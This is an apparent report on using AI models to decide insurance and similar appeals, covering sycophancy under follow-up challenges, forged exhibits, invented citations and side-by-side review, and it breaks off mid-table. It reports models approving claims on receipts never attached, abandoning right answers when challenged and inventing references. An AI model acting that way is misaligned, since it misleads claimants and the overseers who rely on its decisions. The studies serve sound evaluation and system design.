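Human jurors find it hard to ignore what they have heard. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and a judge's instruction to disregard it did not remove the effect. Explaining why the evidence was inadmissible may have helped jurors disregard it.

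A more recent experiment is harder to interpret. In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) gave 624 mock jurors a murder case in which the inadmissible evidence was an earlier conviction.

| What the mock jurors experienced | Share who convicted |
| --- | --- |
| No inadmissible evidence | 43.5% |
| The evidence, with no objection | 44.7% |
| The evidence and an instruction to disregard it | 46.5% |
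| The evidence, the instruction and four further measures | 37.2% |

The further measures included a promise to disregard inadmissible evidence and a reason to suspect the motives of whoever introduced it. The differences among the four groups were not statistically significant overall. The earlier conviction barely affected verdicts, so the instruction had little influence to correct. If the drop to 37.2% is real, the extra measures overcorrected, since jurors who received them convicted less often than people who had never heard the evidence.

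Chun and Elkins estimate that such effects are about 100 times larger in people than in their models. This comparison probably overstates the models' advantage. An earlier conviction has some bearing on guilt, even if the law excludes it, whereas a hardship story has no bearing on a credit score. Also, nobody gave the nine cases to people, and a loan officer who saw a score of 672 and a minimum of 680 might well refuse every time.

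Two studies by Posner and Saran (2026) compare models and judges on the same cases. *Judge AI* gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A sympathetic portrayal of the defendant influenced the judges but not the model. *Silicon Formalism* used a dispute over which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no measurable effect on either the model or the judges.

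The judges in the car accident case seemed reluctant to apply a law that capped an injured passenger's damages. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges were trying to do justice, and one of the two legal tests may have given them that discretion. The comparison is good evidence that a model will apply a stated rule consistently. Whether sympathy sways people much more easily than a model seems to depend on the case.

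### Why models give way elsewhere

These results seem to clash with *Jagged Judges*, where a persistent AI opponent changed more than half of the yes/no verdicts, but the tasks were very different. Most of Chun and Elkins's cases depended mainly on comparing a number with a threshold, and each model read one submission with no earlier verdict to reconsider. The judges in *Jagged Judges* ruled on contested categories such as toxicity and faced up to ten challenges to a verdict they had already given.

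*The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third experiment, which combined clear rules with a second message. It used 130 requests, such as insurance claims and university petitions, that clearly fail the written criteria because one required item is missing. The model received a fact sheet marked as verified and a note from the customer marked as unverified. Within a single request, arguments, emotional appeals and insults raised the rate of wrong approvals by at most 3.1 points. An invented fact that supplied the missing item raised it by 5.7 to 22.1 points in the four main model families when the models answered without reasoning first.

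Replying to a refusal with only politeness or emotion did not help the customer, winning approval at most 1.9% of the time. But the invented fact usually worked much better as a reply than in a new request. The table shows how often the same false claim won approval.

| Model | In a new request | As a reply to a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning | 0% | 14% |
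| Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning | 3% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, without reasoning | 9% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning | 20% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, without reasoning | 39% | 85% |
| Seed 2.0 Mini, with reasoning | 47% | 95% |

In one case, a customer claimed for a stand mixer and twelve plates without proof of ownership. After the claim was refused, the customer wrote that a receipt was attached, though nothing was. Claude Haiku 5.5 then approved the claim on the grounds that the customer had "now supplied a store receipt". The model refused a fresh copy of the claim that had the same words in its note.

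The models mostly ignored tone, but many accepted a sentence that looked like the missing evidence. This may explain much of the conflict between the studies' findings. An angry or eloquent letter does not look like a receipt when the rule requires one, but almost any argument can look relevant when the rule is about whether a post is toxic. This is still a guess, because the studies used different models and none varied the vagueness of the rules and the number of messages together.

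Removing the anger from a letter at intake is not enough. If intake lists "the patient completed physiotherapy" without noting that only the patient claims this, the adjudicator may accept it. Yao and colleagues recommend adding new evidence to the fact sheet only after a system has confirmed it.

Telling the models that everything a customer writes is unverified cut approvals of the false replies to 5.2% or less for three of the four model families. But with this instruction, Claude Haiku 5.5 also approved fewer deserving requests. Without reasoning, it approved 77% of requests whose fact sheet confirmed the missing item, down from 86%. With reasoning, its approvals fell from 97% to 75% when the confirmation arrived in the conversation as an update to the fact sheet. An insurer that has verified a clinic record should therefore put it in the fact sheet itself and test whether the adjudicator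 accepts it.

### A relevant fact inside a hardship story

Chun and Elkins wrote their stories to contain no relevant facts. This kept the experiment clean but left out the hardest letters, in which the story includes relevant facts. They also tested stories that hinted at evidence and found a shift of 0.3 points, but the interval ran from −6.7 to +7.9, and they had screened out anything that would count as evidence under the rules. When they added immigration cases, they avoided rules with broad waivers, because a moving story might give valid grounds for an exception under such rules.

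Under their triage rules, a patient's distress does not count towards priority, but new confusion does if someone documents it. A frightened husband who writes "she keeps asking me where we are" expresses distress and reports confusion in the same sentence, so a nurse should check. Some rules also make hardship itself the relevant fact. In some of the requests Yao and colleagues wrote, the missing item was the date of a hardship.

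Suppose the insurer receives a sixth letter about the scan, letter (f), which contains these sentences:

| Sentence in letter (f) | What intake should do with it |
| --- | --- |
| "I can't sleep and I'm terrified of losing my job." | Leave it out of the decision, since nothing in the plan makes it relevant |
| "My sister has driven me to the clinic every Tuesday since March." | Record a possible claim of physiotherapy, and ask what the visits were for |
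| "Last week my foot dragged on the stairs, which it never used to do." | Record a possible claim of growing weakness, and ask the doctor about it |
| "Your last letter was an insult." | Leave it out of the decision |

A careless summary might read "the patient describes pain, anxiety and difficulty travelling, and asks for compassion". This is accurate but leaves out both facts that could win the appeal. The model needs the plan's requirements and exceptions in front of it when it reads the letter, because it can recognise that the dragging foot matters only if it knows about the waiver clause.

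The confirmation step is supposed to catch such omissions, and whether intake does more good than harm can depend on how often it succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 250 of 1,000 appeals are sound, and that the adjudicator grants every sound appeal whose decisive fact reaches it. When it reads whole letters, it also wrongly grants 75 of the other 750. With summaries, it wrongly grants only 30, which prevents 45 unnecessary scans, but the summaries omit the decisive fact from 20 sound appeals. If half of those patients notice the omission, the other 10 go without a scan they should have had. If a missed scan is four times as harmful as an unnecessary one, those 10 missed scans do as much harm as 40 unnecessary ones, so the summaries are slightly better overall. If only a quarter notice, 15 patients miss scans, which does as much harm as 60 unnecessary scans, and whole letters would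 have been better.

It would be better to show the patient a list of the plan's requirements and exceptions, with what the model found for each, than to ask "Is this summary correct?", which will probably reveal few omissions. The patient who wrote letter (f) may agree that every word of the summary is accurate without knowing that the dragging foot matters. An entry such as "Weakness in a leg that is getting worse: nothing found in your letter" shows the patient what to correct. The patient should also see which sentences the model left out and be able to put one back with a reason.

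The insurer should always keep the original letter. Before refusing an appeal, it could have a separate model reread the letter only for facts that match a clause in the plan. That model would quote any the summary missed, without recommending a decision. The insurer could skip this step when the appeal has already succeeded, since a missed fact in the patient's favour would not change the outcome.

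When a rule is a plain threshold, the insurer may do better to leave the letter in the file. The models in Chun and Elkins's experiment already ignored the stories in such cases, so removing the stories gains little and risks losing a fact. A requirement such as "growing weakness" leaves more room for tone to influence the decision and makes it harder for the intake model to identify which sentences are only tone.

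## Checking forged evidence and AI-written appeals

After intake lists the claims and exhibits in a letter, the insurer has to check whether the claims are true and the exhibits are genuine, because an adjudicator that responds to evidence gives people a reason to forge it.

Forgery also hurts honest patients. In the scan example, 80% of wrongly refused patients and 4% of rightly refused ones had a clinic record. If the insurer stops verifying records and another 10% of rightly refused patients send a forged one, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 6 (80/14), and the probability that the refusal was wrong falls from 69% to 39%. With a threshold of 50%, the insurer should then turn down everyone who sends only a record, including people who did the physiotherapy. If it checks records and catches nine in ten forgeries, the probability rises back to 64%.

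Penalties matter too, because a forger who risks only another refusal loses nothing by trying. If a scan is worth $1,000 to the patient and the insurer catches half of all forgeries, the patient loses money on average by forging once the penalty exceeds $1,000. If the insurer catches nine in ten, the penalty need only exceed about $111. Better checks therefore allow milder penalties, which do less harm to people who are wrongly accused.

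### Four questions about an exhibit

Software should start by confirming that the exhibit exists, since a model may approve a claim because of a receipt that nobody attached. For a clinic record that does exist, the insurer needs to ask:

1. **Is it authentic?** An AI may have generated the record, or someone may have changed the dates on a real one.
2. **Does it come from the source it names?** A letter with the clinic's logo may come from someone who never worked there.
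3. **Does it say what the appeal says it says?** The patient may claim six weeks of treatment when the record shows two visits.
4. **Does it bear on the disputed rule?** Six weeks of physiotherapy for a shoulder may not meet a requirement about the back.

A model can compare the record with the letter and the plan in seconds, but finding out who issued the record may take a phone call. So it makes sense to drop irrelevant exhibits before authenticating the rest.

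An exhibit can pass most of these checks and still be fraudulent. The British insurer Admiral has seen people resubmit a photo of the same damaged car with a different number plate, according to Autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims*. The dents in the photo are real, so examining them would not reveal the fraud.

### Inspecting the file or asking the source

People are poor at spotting fake photographs. *Accidents that never happened* (2025), a report by the consulting firm Milliman, found that even experienced professionals did no better than chance with AI-manipulated pictures of damaged cars. Niels van der Laan, a partner at the firm, gave the Dutch Association of Insurers a slightly lower figure, saying that participants who judged twenty images were right 46% of the time. A claims handler would also have the rest of the file, which should help.

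Software has mixed results in detecting forged evidence. Milliman found that checking a file's metadata (the date, place and device details stored with it) can expose a fake, but that these checks are easy to get around and advanced forensic tools often struggle. People and software may miss different signs of forgery. Van der Laan described a picture of a broken wing mirror whose reflection showed the mirror intact, a clue that a person might notice more easily than a program.

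Even a good detector mostly raises false alarms when forgeries are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 exhibits include 100 forgeries, and that a detector catches 90% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine exhibits. It flags 90 forgeries and 495 genuine exhibits, so about 85% of its flags are wrong. If the detector flags a medical scan, that is a good reason to call the clinic that issued it, but not enough on its own to reject the scan. The German insurers' association (GDV) likewise warns in *When images lie* that a single suspicious detail does not prove fraud. Its members check whether the pictures, documents, dates and description of events fit together.

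Asking the clinic is probably the best check, because it works however convincing the forgery looks. The insurer should get the phone number from an independent directory, since a forger can print any number on a letterhead. It should also ask the clinic for the treatment dates instead of reading them out for someone to confirm. The drawbacks are staff time, delay and the need for the patient's permission. A university can check a claim about a failed upload against its server log, and an employer can ask a registrar about a degree.

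Digital signatures offer much of the same assurance as calling the clinic. The clinic's system uses a secret key to compute a code from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes one date in the file, the code no longer matches. Image provenance applies the same idea to photographs. A camera or app signs each picture when taking it, and editing software can add a signed record of each change.

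| Check | What a good result establishes | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the source | The clinic holds a matching record | The clinic made a mistake or took part in the fraud |
| Signed record | The clinic's key signed this file, and nobody has changed it since | The record was wrong from the start, or someone stole the key |
| Image provenance | Which device or app signed the picture, and which edits it recorded | The camera photographed a screen or another car |
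| Forensic detection | The software found no sign of forgery | The software missed it |

A missing signature proves little, since many genuine documents have none. An insurer can avoid part of the problem by requesting a video or providing an app that takes the photograph on the spot, as Van der Laan suggests.

### How common forged exhibits are

Good figures on AI-made exhibits in insurance are scarce. VentaVid's *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026) reports that a search across 18 markets found no published measurement of the share of claim photographs that are AI-generated or manipulated. It also traces a widely quoted "300% rise in deepfake claims" to an Allianz UK figure about ordinary photo-editing apps. VentaVid sells technology for capturing evidence, so it benefits from concern about forgery.

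Insurers mostly publish fraud totals that don't count AI forgeries separately. Aviva (2026) identified more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million across its British brands in 2025. It says AI-generated images and manipulated documents are appearing in a growing number of claims, particularly for cars, but gives no count. The Association of British Insurers counted 98,400 fraudulent claims in 2024, 12% more than the year before, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Fraud in UK Topped £1B in 2024* (2025). Some of that rise may reflect better detection. The Polish Chamber of Insurance says free AI tools now let people without specialist knowledge produce credible forgeries. This is plausible, but its totals don't separate AI from other methods either.

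Individual cases are a poor guide to how common forgery is, because obvious fakes are the most likely to become public. VentaVid lists an AI-generated photograph of a pair of glasses with three arms, which a Norwegian insurer caught, and a Belgian picture of water damage with an extra window. To estimate its own forgery rate, an insurer could check every exhibit in a random sample with its source, including those that look fine.

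### Invented citations

Courts provide better evidence, because anyone with access to the case reports can check a legal citation. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in cases where a party relied on AI-invented material, usually fake citations. It listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026). Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) shows that US decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by October 2026. These are minimum numbers, since Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that the party had relied on invented material. In one entry, from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India, the AI user is listed as a judge, so an adjudicator's own citations need checking too.

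*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, measures how well AI catches such errors. The test consists mostly of real appeal briefs into which the researchers inserted false citations. They gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and the web. The table shows the share of each type of error it caught, with a rough equivalent from the scan example.

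| Error in the citation | Equivalent for a clinic record | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case does not exist | The clinic never issued the record | 100% |
| The reference leads to a different case | The record belongs to another patient | 97.1% |
| The quotation is wrong | The letter misquotes the record | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the argument | The record does not show what the patient says it shows | 84.0% |
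| The page number is wrong | The letter cites the wrong page | 18.2% |

With search, GPT-5 caught 82.8% of the errors overall, nearly 20 percentage points more than without it. Looking up a citation is like calling the clinic, and it worked almost perfectly for checking whether a case existed. The low figure for page numbers is also due to limited access, because free databases often leave out the official pagination.

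The 84% is less reassuring, because a letter could cite a real clause in the insurance plan but misstate what it says, and a checker with this record would miss about one such error in six. Newer models may do better. An organisation would also need to know how often its checker rejects genuine citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), the source of these results, reports that about a quarter of the citations in the test were false and that this does not reflect the real rate. If errors are rarer in practice, false alarms will make up a larger share of what the checker flags.

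### Appeals that an AI wrote

A forged record misleads the insurer no matter how it was made, but a letter written by AI can be entirely true. Refusing to read AI-written letters would mostly hurt people who struggle to write their own.

McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could write usable appeals against insurers' refusals to pay for radiology procedures. Their DENIED-AI pilot, *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures*, used one simulated case and four models that are now old, including Claude 3.5 and ChatGPT-4o. Four radiologists scored the letters without knowing which model had written them. The letters averaged 3.9 out of 5 for content and 4.3 for grammar and structure, though the radiologists agreed with one another slightly less than would be expected by chance. They thought 73% of the letters would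 be useful as templates and 71% would take less than ten minutes to edit.

The references were much worse. The letters contained 44 in total. ChatGPT-4o made up 29% of its references, and the other three models made up 80% of theirs. Yet the radiologists flagged hallucinations in 58% of their assessments of ChatGPT-4o's letters, compared with 25% for the other models. They may have been flagging other mistakes, but the mismatch suggests that even expert readers have to look references up. The letters were not sent to an insurer, so the pilot did not test whether they would win.

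Newer models still invent medical sources. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* checked 300 references on neurocritical care from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. It found errors in 55% of them, and 28.3% matched no existing publication. Models may be better at writing clinical arguments. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) scored Claude Sonnet 4.5's letters requesting approval at an average of 11.98 out of 12, although such letters still needed administrative details from other sources.

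Several services now write appeals for patients. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Power to the Patients* (2025), Fight Health Insurance is free for individual patients and charges medical practices and drugmakers' support teams. Claimable charges $50 a case and restricts its model to a chosen set of medical studies, insurance law, clinical policies and earlier appeals, to keep it from making things up. Claimable says that about three in four of its users get their denials reversed, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*, which cites a Bloomberg story. That rate could reflect good letters, but also an easier mix of cases, since Claimable covers only certain conditions and treatments. A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong.

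Mello and colleagues, who are independent researchers, say in Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) that AI could lower the barriers to appealing and help correct wrongful denials. The article also notes that no public data show whether AI makes insurance outcomes better or worse.

PYMNTS reports that Claimable sometimes also sends its appeal letters to executives, politicians and journalists. This puts pressure on the insurer but adds no evidence that the plan covers the treatment. Patients may have good reason to try it if insurers respond to embarrassment. The insurer can reduce that incentive by keeping the list of recipients out of the adjudicator's file. Claimable has also signed deals with four drugmakers to appeal on behalf of patients. A drugmaker gains from every approved prescription for its product, so it has a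 reason to pay for weak appeals as well as strong ones.

In the earlier example, 30 wrongly refused patients and 90 rightly refused ones appealed. Suppose AI letters raise these numbers to 60 and 360. An adjudicator that accepts 80% of sound appeals and 10% of unsound ones then approves 24 more necessary scans and 27 more unnecessary ones. The result is clearly better than before if a missed scan does four times as much harm as an unnecessary one, and slightly worse if they do equal harm. If the adjudicator accepted 40% of unsound appeals, it would approve 108 more unnecessary scans, and the result would be worse than before even if a missed scan did four times as much harm. These figures don't include the cost of answering 300 more appeals.

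The value of letters that are easy to write depends on how well the adjudicator tells sound appeals from unsound ones. It can no longer rely on effort or polish, and detecting AI-written text would not help much, since honest and dishonest people use the same tools. At intake, the insurer can ask the patient whether each claim is true, because a chatbot may have added a treatment that never took place. The adjudicator must judge submitted text without following any instructions in it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

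### When nobody can verify a document

The burden of proof determines who loses when a question stays unresolved. If patients always bear it, those whose clinic has closed or does not answer the phone suffer, but if the insurer always bears it, forgers will learn to name clinics that no longer exist.

It seems fairest to put the burden of proof on whichever side can get the evidence more easily. A platform holds its own server logs, so a user should not have to prove from outside that an upload failed. A patient can usually request a clinic record, but an insurer that never called the clinic should not hold the lack of verification against the patient. Liu and colleagues argue similarly that Canadian courts can reasonably expect people without lawyers to check that a cited case exists, because a free database covers most Canadian court opinions, whereas many American opinions are behind paywalls.

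Past conduct can justify a heavier burden. After a self-represented litigant in Montana cited invented cases, a federal court ordered the litigant to provide hard copies of the source for every authority, according to Charlotin's database. Demanding that from everyone would discourage many honest people.

An unverifiable document is still evidence, though weak. In the example at the start of this section, the probability that the refusal was wrong was 39% with an unchecked record. That is below 50%, but if a missed scan does four times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the threshold for approval falls to 20%, and the insurer could reasonably approve the scan. Once people know this, forgers may start naming clinics that can't be reached, which would make such records weaker evidence. The insurer can ask for another record of the treatment, such as appointment messages, card payments or the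 referring doctor's notes.

An insurer can uphold a refusal for lack of proof without accusing the patient of forgery. In Germany, GDV notes, people who falsify documents risk losing their cover and facing criminal consequences, so an insurer should need positive evidence before making that accusation. If AI wrote the letter, the patient may not know that a reference is false. According to Charlotin, an appeal court in Texas could find almost none of the cases cited in one brief, but it warned the litigant and still decided the merits. An insurer that did the same would ignore a fake medical study and still read the genuine clinic record submitted with it.

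Organisations also have to prove that their own evidence is authentic. Insurance Times quotes a warning that claimants are starting to challenge insurers' digital evidence as AI-generated. A bare accusation should not be enough to exclude a photograph. But if a claimant gives a specific reason for doubt, the insurer should have to produce the original file and a log of everyone who handled it, since it can keep both.

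## Deciding again outside the conversation

Once the insurer has checked the evidence, it still has to decide whether the refusal was wrong. If the AI that refused the scan does this in the same chat, it has the patient's anger, every repeated letter and its own earlier answer in front of it. A second decision-maker can start from a clean file instead. With an AI, such a fresh review could work like this:

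1. Software opens a new session, so the reviewing model has no record of the exchange with the patient.
2. The reviewer receives the plan, the doctor's request and the verified fact sheet.
3. It also receives two short statements in the same format, one for the original decision and one for the challenge. Nothing in them shows who wrote which.
4. It chooses the statement that the plan and the file support, and quotes the passages it relied on.
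5. Software compares this answer with the first decision. If they differ, a person or another system confirms the error before the insurer reverses the refusal.

For letter (e), one statement might read "The plan does not yet cover the scan, because it requires six weeks of physiotherapy and the file shows none." The other might read "The plan covers the scan now, because a clause waives physiotherapy for growing weakness in a leg and the doctor's request mentions that weakness." The reviewer can check both. Letter (c) can be summarized as "The plan covers the scan because the specialist has a high standing", which is much less impressive without the fluent prose around it. The fourth copy of that letter produces the same statement as the first.

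The reviewer can still guess that the patient wants the scan and that the insurer refused it. It is easier to hide who wrote what in a dispute between two users of a platform, where either user could hold either position.

### The main test of side-by-side review

In 2025, Kim and Khashabi tested whether the same argument persuades a model less when it appears in a comparison than when it comes from a user. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions from five collections, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. For each question they paired a model's answer and reasoning with those of another model that disagreed. They picked the pairs so that the first model was wrong about half the time, and whenever it was wrong, the other model was right.

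In the conversation, each model received the opposing argument as a user's reply. In the comparison, it received a single prompt with the question and both arguments, labeled "First Response" and "Second Response", and chose between them.

| Model | Right answers abandoned in conversation | Right answers abandoned in comparison | Wrong answers corrected in conversation | Wrong answers corrected in comparison |
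| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |

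Seven of the eight models abandoned fewer right answers in the comparison, though DeepSeek V3's difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini abandoned more. But the same seven models also corrected fewer of their mistakes, so part of the effect was that they changed their answers less often.

The gap between the correction rate and the abandonment rate measures how well a model distinguished good challenges from bad ones. It averaged 21.1 points in the conversation and 24.6 in the comparison. Almost all of that improvement came from Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout, whose gaps widened by 15 and 13 points. The average change for the other six models was about zero. GPT-4.1's gap, for example, went from 25.5 to 26.3 points, though its lower abandonment rate still helps an organisation whose first decisions are mostly right.

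The most persuasive reply was the bare assertion "The answer should be C", which the models adopted 84.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a full argument. In response to it, they abandoned 75.7% of their right answers, and the gap fell to 17.1 points. Kim and Khashabi did not put bare assertions into the comparison, so the difference between 24.6 and 17.1 reflects both the setting and the missing reasoning. It is fairer to compare 24.6 with the 21.1 points for full arguments.

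Because the comparison removed the conversation, hid the authorship and told the model to analyse both sides, it is also unclear which of these changes helped. And applying an insurance plan is harder than answering a multiple-choice question.

### Newer evidence

All eight models are now old, and there seems to be no direct replication with current ones. *The Follow-Up Effect* comes fairly close, since several of its newer models were much more likely to accept an invented receipt when it came in reply to a refusal than in a new request. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) found that some newer flagship models resisted social pressure that had worked on models from autumn 2025, but still gave way to arguments. Moving a case out of the conversation may therefore help these models less than it helped Llama 3.3.

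*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of five open-weight models on 500 medical questions. A false claim appeared either in the user's first message or as a challenge after the model had answered correctly. The models gave in 2.53% of the time when the claim came first and 6.99% when it came as a challenge. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which gave in less than 1% of the time either way. SycEval, an earlier study on the same collection of questions, found the opposite pattern, so the advantage of a single message may depend on the models or the wording.

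In this experiment, putting the verified answer in the model's instructions cut the error rate from 3.73% to 1.34% when the false claim came first, but only from 7.80% to 6.30% when the claim came as a challenge to the model's earlier answer. So a fresh reviewer may make better use of verified facts in its file than a model whose answer has been challenged.

A model in a new session may also be more easily misled by fabricated citations. Several fabricated sources raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08% when they came first, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% when they came as a challenge. The models' written reasoning suggests they examined the sources more closely once they had an answer to compare them with. The insurer should therefore check every citation before opening the new session.

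### Who appears to be speaking

An appeal letter is a first-person account, and some models favour the narrator. *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, by Farzi, Dietz and Carton, tested four models on disputes between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack, asking which editor's behaviour was more problematic. When the researchers replaced the attacker's username with "Me" and changed nothing else, the share of verdicts that blamed the attacker fell from 66.7% to 58.5%. When the models saw only the build-up to the attack, the same change lowered the share from 48.2% to 38.3%.

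In that second version, 40.6% of the verdicts that had blamed the attacker changed. Some of these changes are noise, because the models answered with some randomness. On the question of whether the conversation ended in an attack, 17.1% of the original "yes" answers also changed, even though the average barely moved. GPT-4.1 mini blamed the attacker only 1–2 percentage points less often under the name "Me", while the smallest Llama model did so about 20 points less often. A platform can easily replace "I" with "User 1" before the review.

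Other speakers can be more persuasive than the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models could answer and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. The models gave the wrong answer more often when the endorsement came from the user than from an unnamed third person, and far more often still when it came from an apparently reliable source, such as a professor or a textbook. Telling the models that the user would never see their answer made little difference, so keeping the reviewer's verdict private is unlikely to help much. The insurer has to remove claims of rank from the arguments, though the fact sheet should still show the source of each fact.

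The same experiment gives a reason to change the file before looking for a more stubborn model. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from an apparently reliable source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so Opus 5, which yielded less to users, also accepted fewer sound corrections. Instructions to resist the user also reduced changes to both correct and wrong answers.

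Studies disagree about which labels matter most. In the medical experiment, a challenger's claim to be a physician multiplied the odds of giving in by 2.6, compared with a layperson's challenge. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found that users' claims of expertise mattered little in factual questions. They tried 21 phrasings on 14 open-weight models, and the most harmful was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this phrasing cut accuracy by 29 percentage points. An organisation that removes all such labels does not need to know which ones affect its model.

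The label on the original decision should be treated the same way. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) challenged seven models with arguments for wrong answers. When the prompt said that the model had written the argument in an earlier session, models abandoned their right answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average. A reviewer that knows it wrote the refusal might likewise give the refusal too much credit.

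### How to put the question

Asking a model whether the patient is right is riskier than asking it what the plan says. *From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) gave five small models the same answers in two forms, asking either whether a statement was correct or whether a speaker was correct. GPT-4o mini accepted 75.1% of the right answers when a speaker gave them, up from 60.2% when they were statements, but it rejected only 67.3% of the speaker's wrong answers, down from 80.3%. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, so adding a speaker mainly made it more agreeable. Llama 3.1 8B became slightly more critical instead.

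Turning a claim into a question also reduces sycophancy. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) compared questions such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" with statements that made the same point. Responses to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy. Sycophancy fell most when a separate model rewrote the statement as a question and passed on only the question. It fell less when one model did both the rewriting and the answering, and least when the model was told not to be sycophantic.

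The topics were debatable and the graders scored behaviour such as flattery and excessive agreement, so these results do not show that the answers became more accurate. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that an instruction against sycophancy made a Llama model agree more and made two Claude models disagree too readily.

For letter (e), the intake model could rewrite "Your AI ignored the waiver clause" as "Does the plan waive physiotherapy for growing weakness in a leg, and does the file show such weakness?" This removes the accusation but keeps the patient's argument, which a vaguer question such as "Was the refusal correct?" would lose.

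The reviewer also needs the rules. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), models revised their answers after an AI judge reported problems. When the judge had not seen the requirements, these revisions broke more answers than they fixed, with judges from different model families. When a Claude Haiku judge saw the requirements, the revisions fixed more answers than they broke on all three sets of tasks. With a Gemini judge, showing the requirements did not produce a net gain on two of the three. If the waiver clause is in an appendix to the plan, the reviewer's file should include that appendix.

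### Order effects

Side-by-side review can also be biased, because some models favour whichever text comes first or second. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges on pairs of answers shown in both orders. If order did not matter, the text in first place would win half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that share, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points off and Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points off. Repeating the question in the same order would not have revealed the bias in Flash or Qwen, because both were highly consistent when the order stayed the same.

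A model's preference for the first or second text can change with the task, so a fixed correction would be unreliable. *BayesJudge* (2026) swapped the order of two texts and found 329 inconsistent preferences in GPT-4o mini. In 273 of them, the model chose whichever text came second both times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the same model favoured the first text on 21 of 29 questions.

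Order may explain why GPT-4o mini differed from the other models in Kim and Khashabi's experiment. They do not report swapping the two responses. If the challenge always came second, a model that preferred the second response would have appeared to favor challenges.

The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a verdict that stays the same and recording a tie if it changes. Suppose a reviewer follows the evidence in 800 of 1,000 appeals and picks whichever statement comes second in the other 200. Those 200 appeals all succeed if the challenge comes second and all fail if it comes first. Running both orders identifies them because their verdicts change.

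However, an appeal cannot end in a tie. Keeping the first decision in all 200 cases would avoid random reversals but would also reject some sound appeals. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that order matters most when two texts are close in quality, so many of these cases are probably hard. It makes sense to send them to another reviewer.

### A different model or a panel

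Having a different model review the appeal avoids some of the first model's blind spots, but the choice of model matters a great deal. In the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, the share of right answers that models abandoned ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%. When the researchers had models challenge one another, the model under challenge accounted for 77% of the variation and the model that wrote the argument for only 12%. The insurer's choice of reviewing model therefore affects the outcome more than the appellant's choice of letter-writing tool. These tests used only right answers and wrong arguments, so a model that abandoned few answers might reject sound arguments too.

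A panel of models can catch errors that a single model makes. Islam and colleagues used a panel to label the data in their study of images. A GPT model and a Claude model judged each response, and a Gemini model decided when they disagreed, which happened in about a fifth of cases. The panel therefore needed about 2.2 judgments per response on average, instead of the three needed if every model had judged every response.

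A panel helps less when its members make the same mistakes. The table uses invented numbers to show 1,000 appeals under three assumptions, with reviewers who are each right 80% of the time. In the middle row, 100 cases mislead every reviewer, and errors in the other 900 are independent.

| How the reviewers' errors are related | Wrong majority decisions | Of these, unanimous |
| --- | --- | --- |
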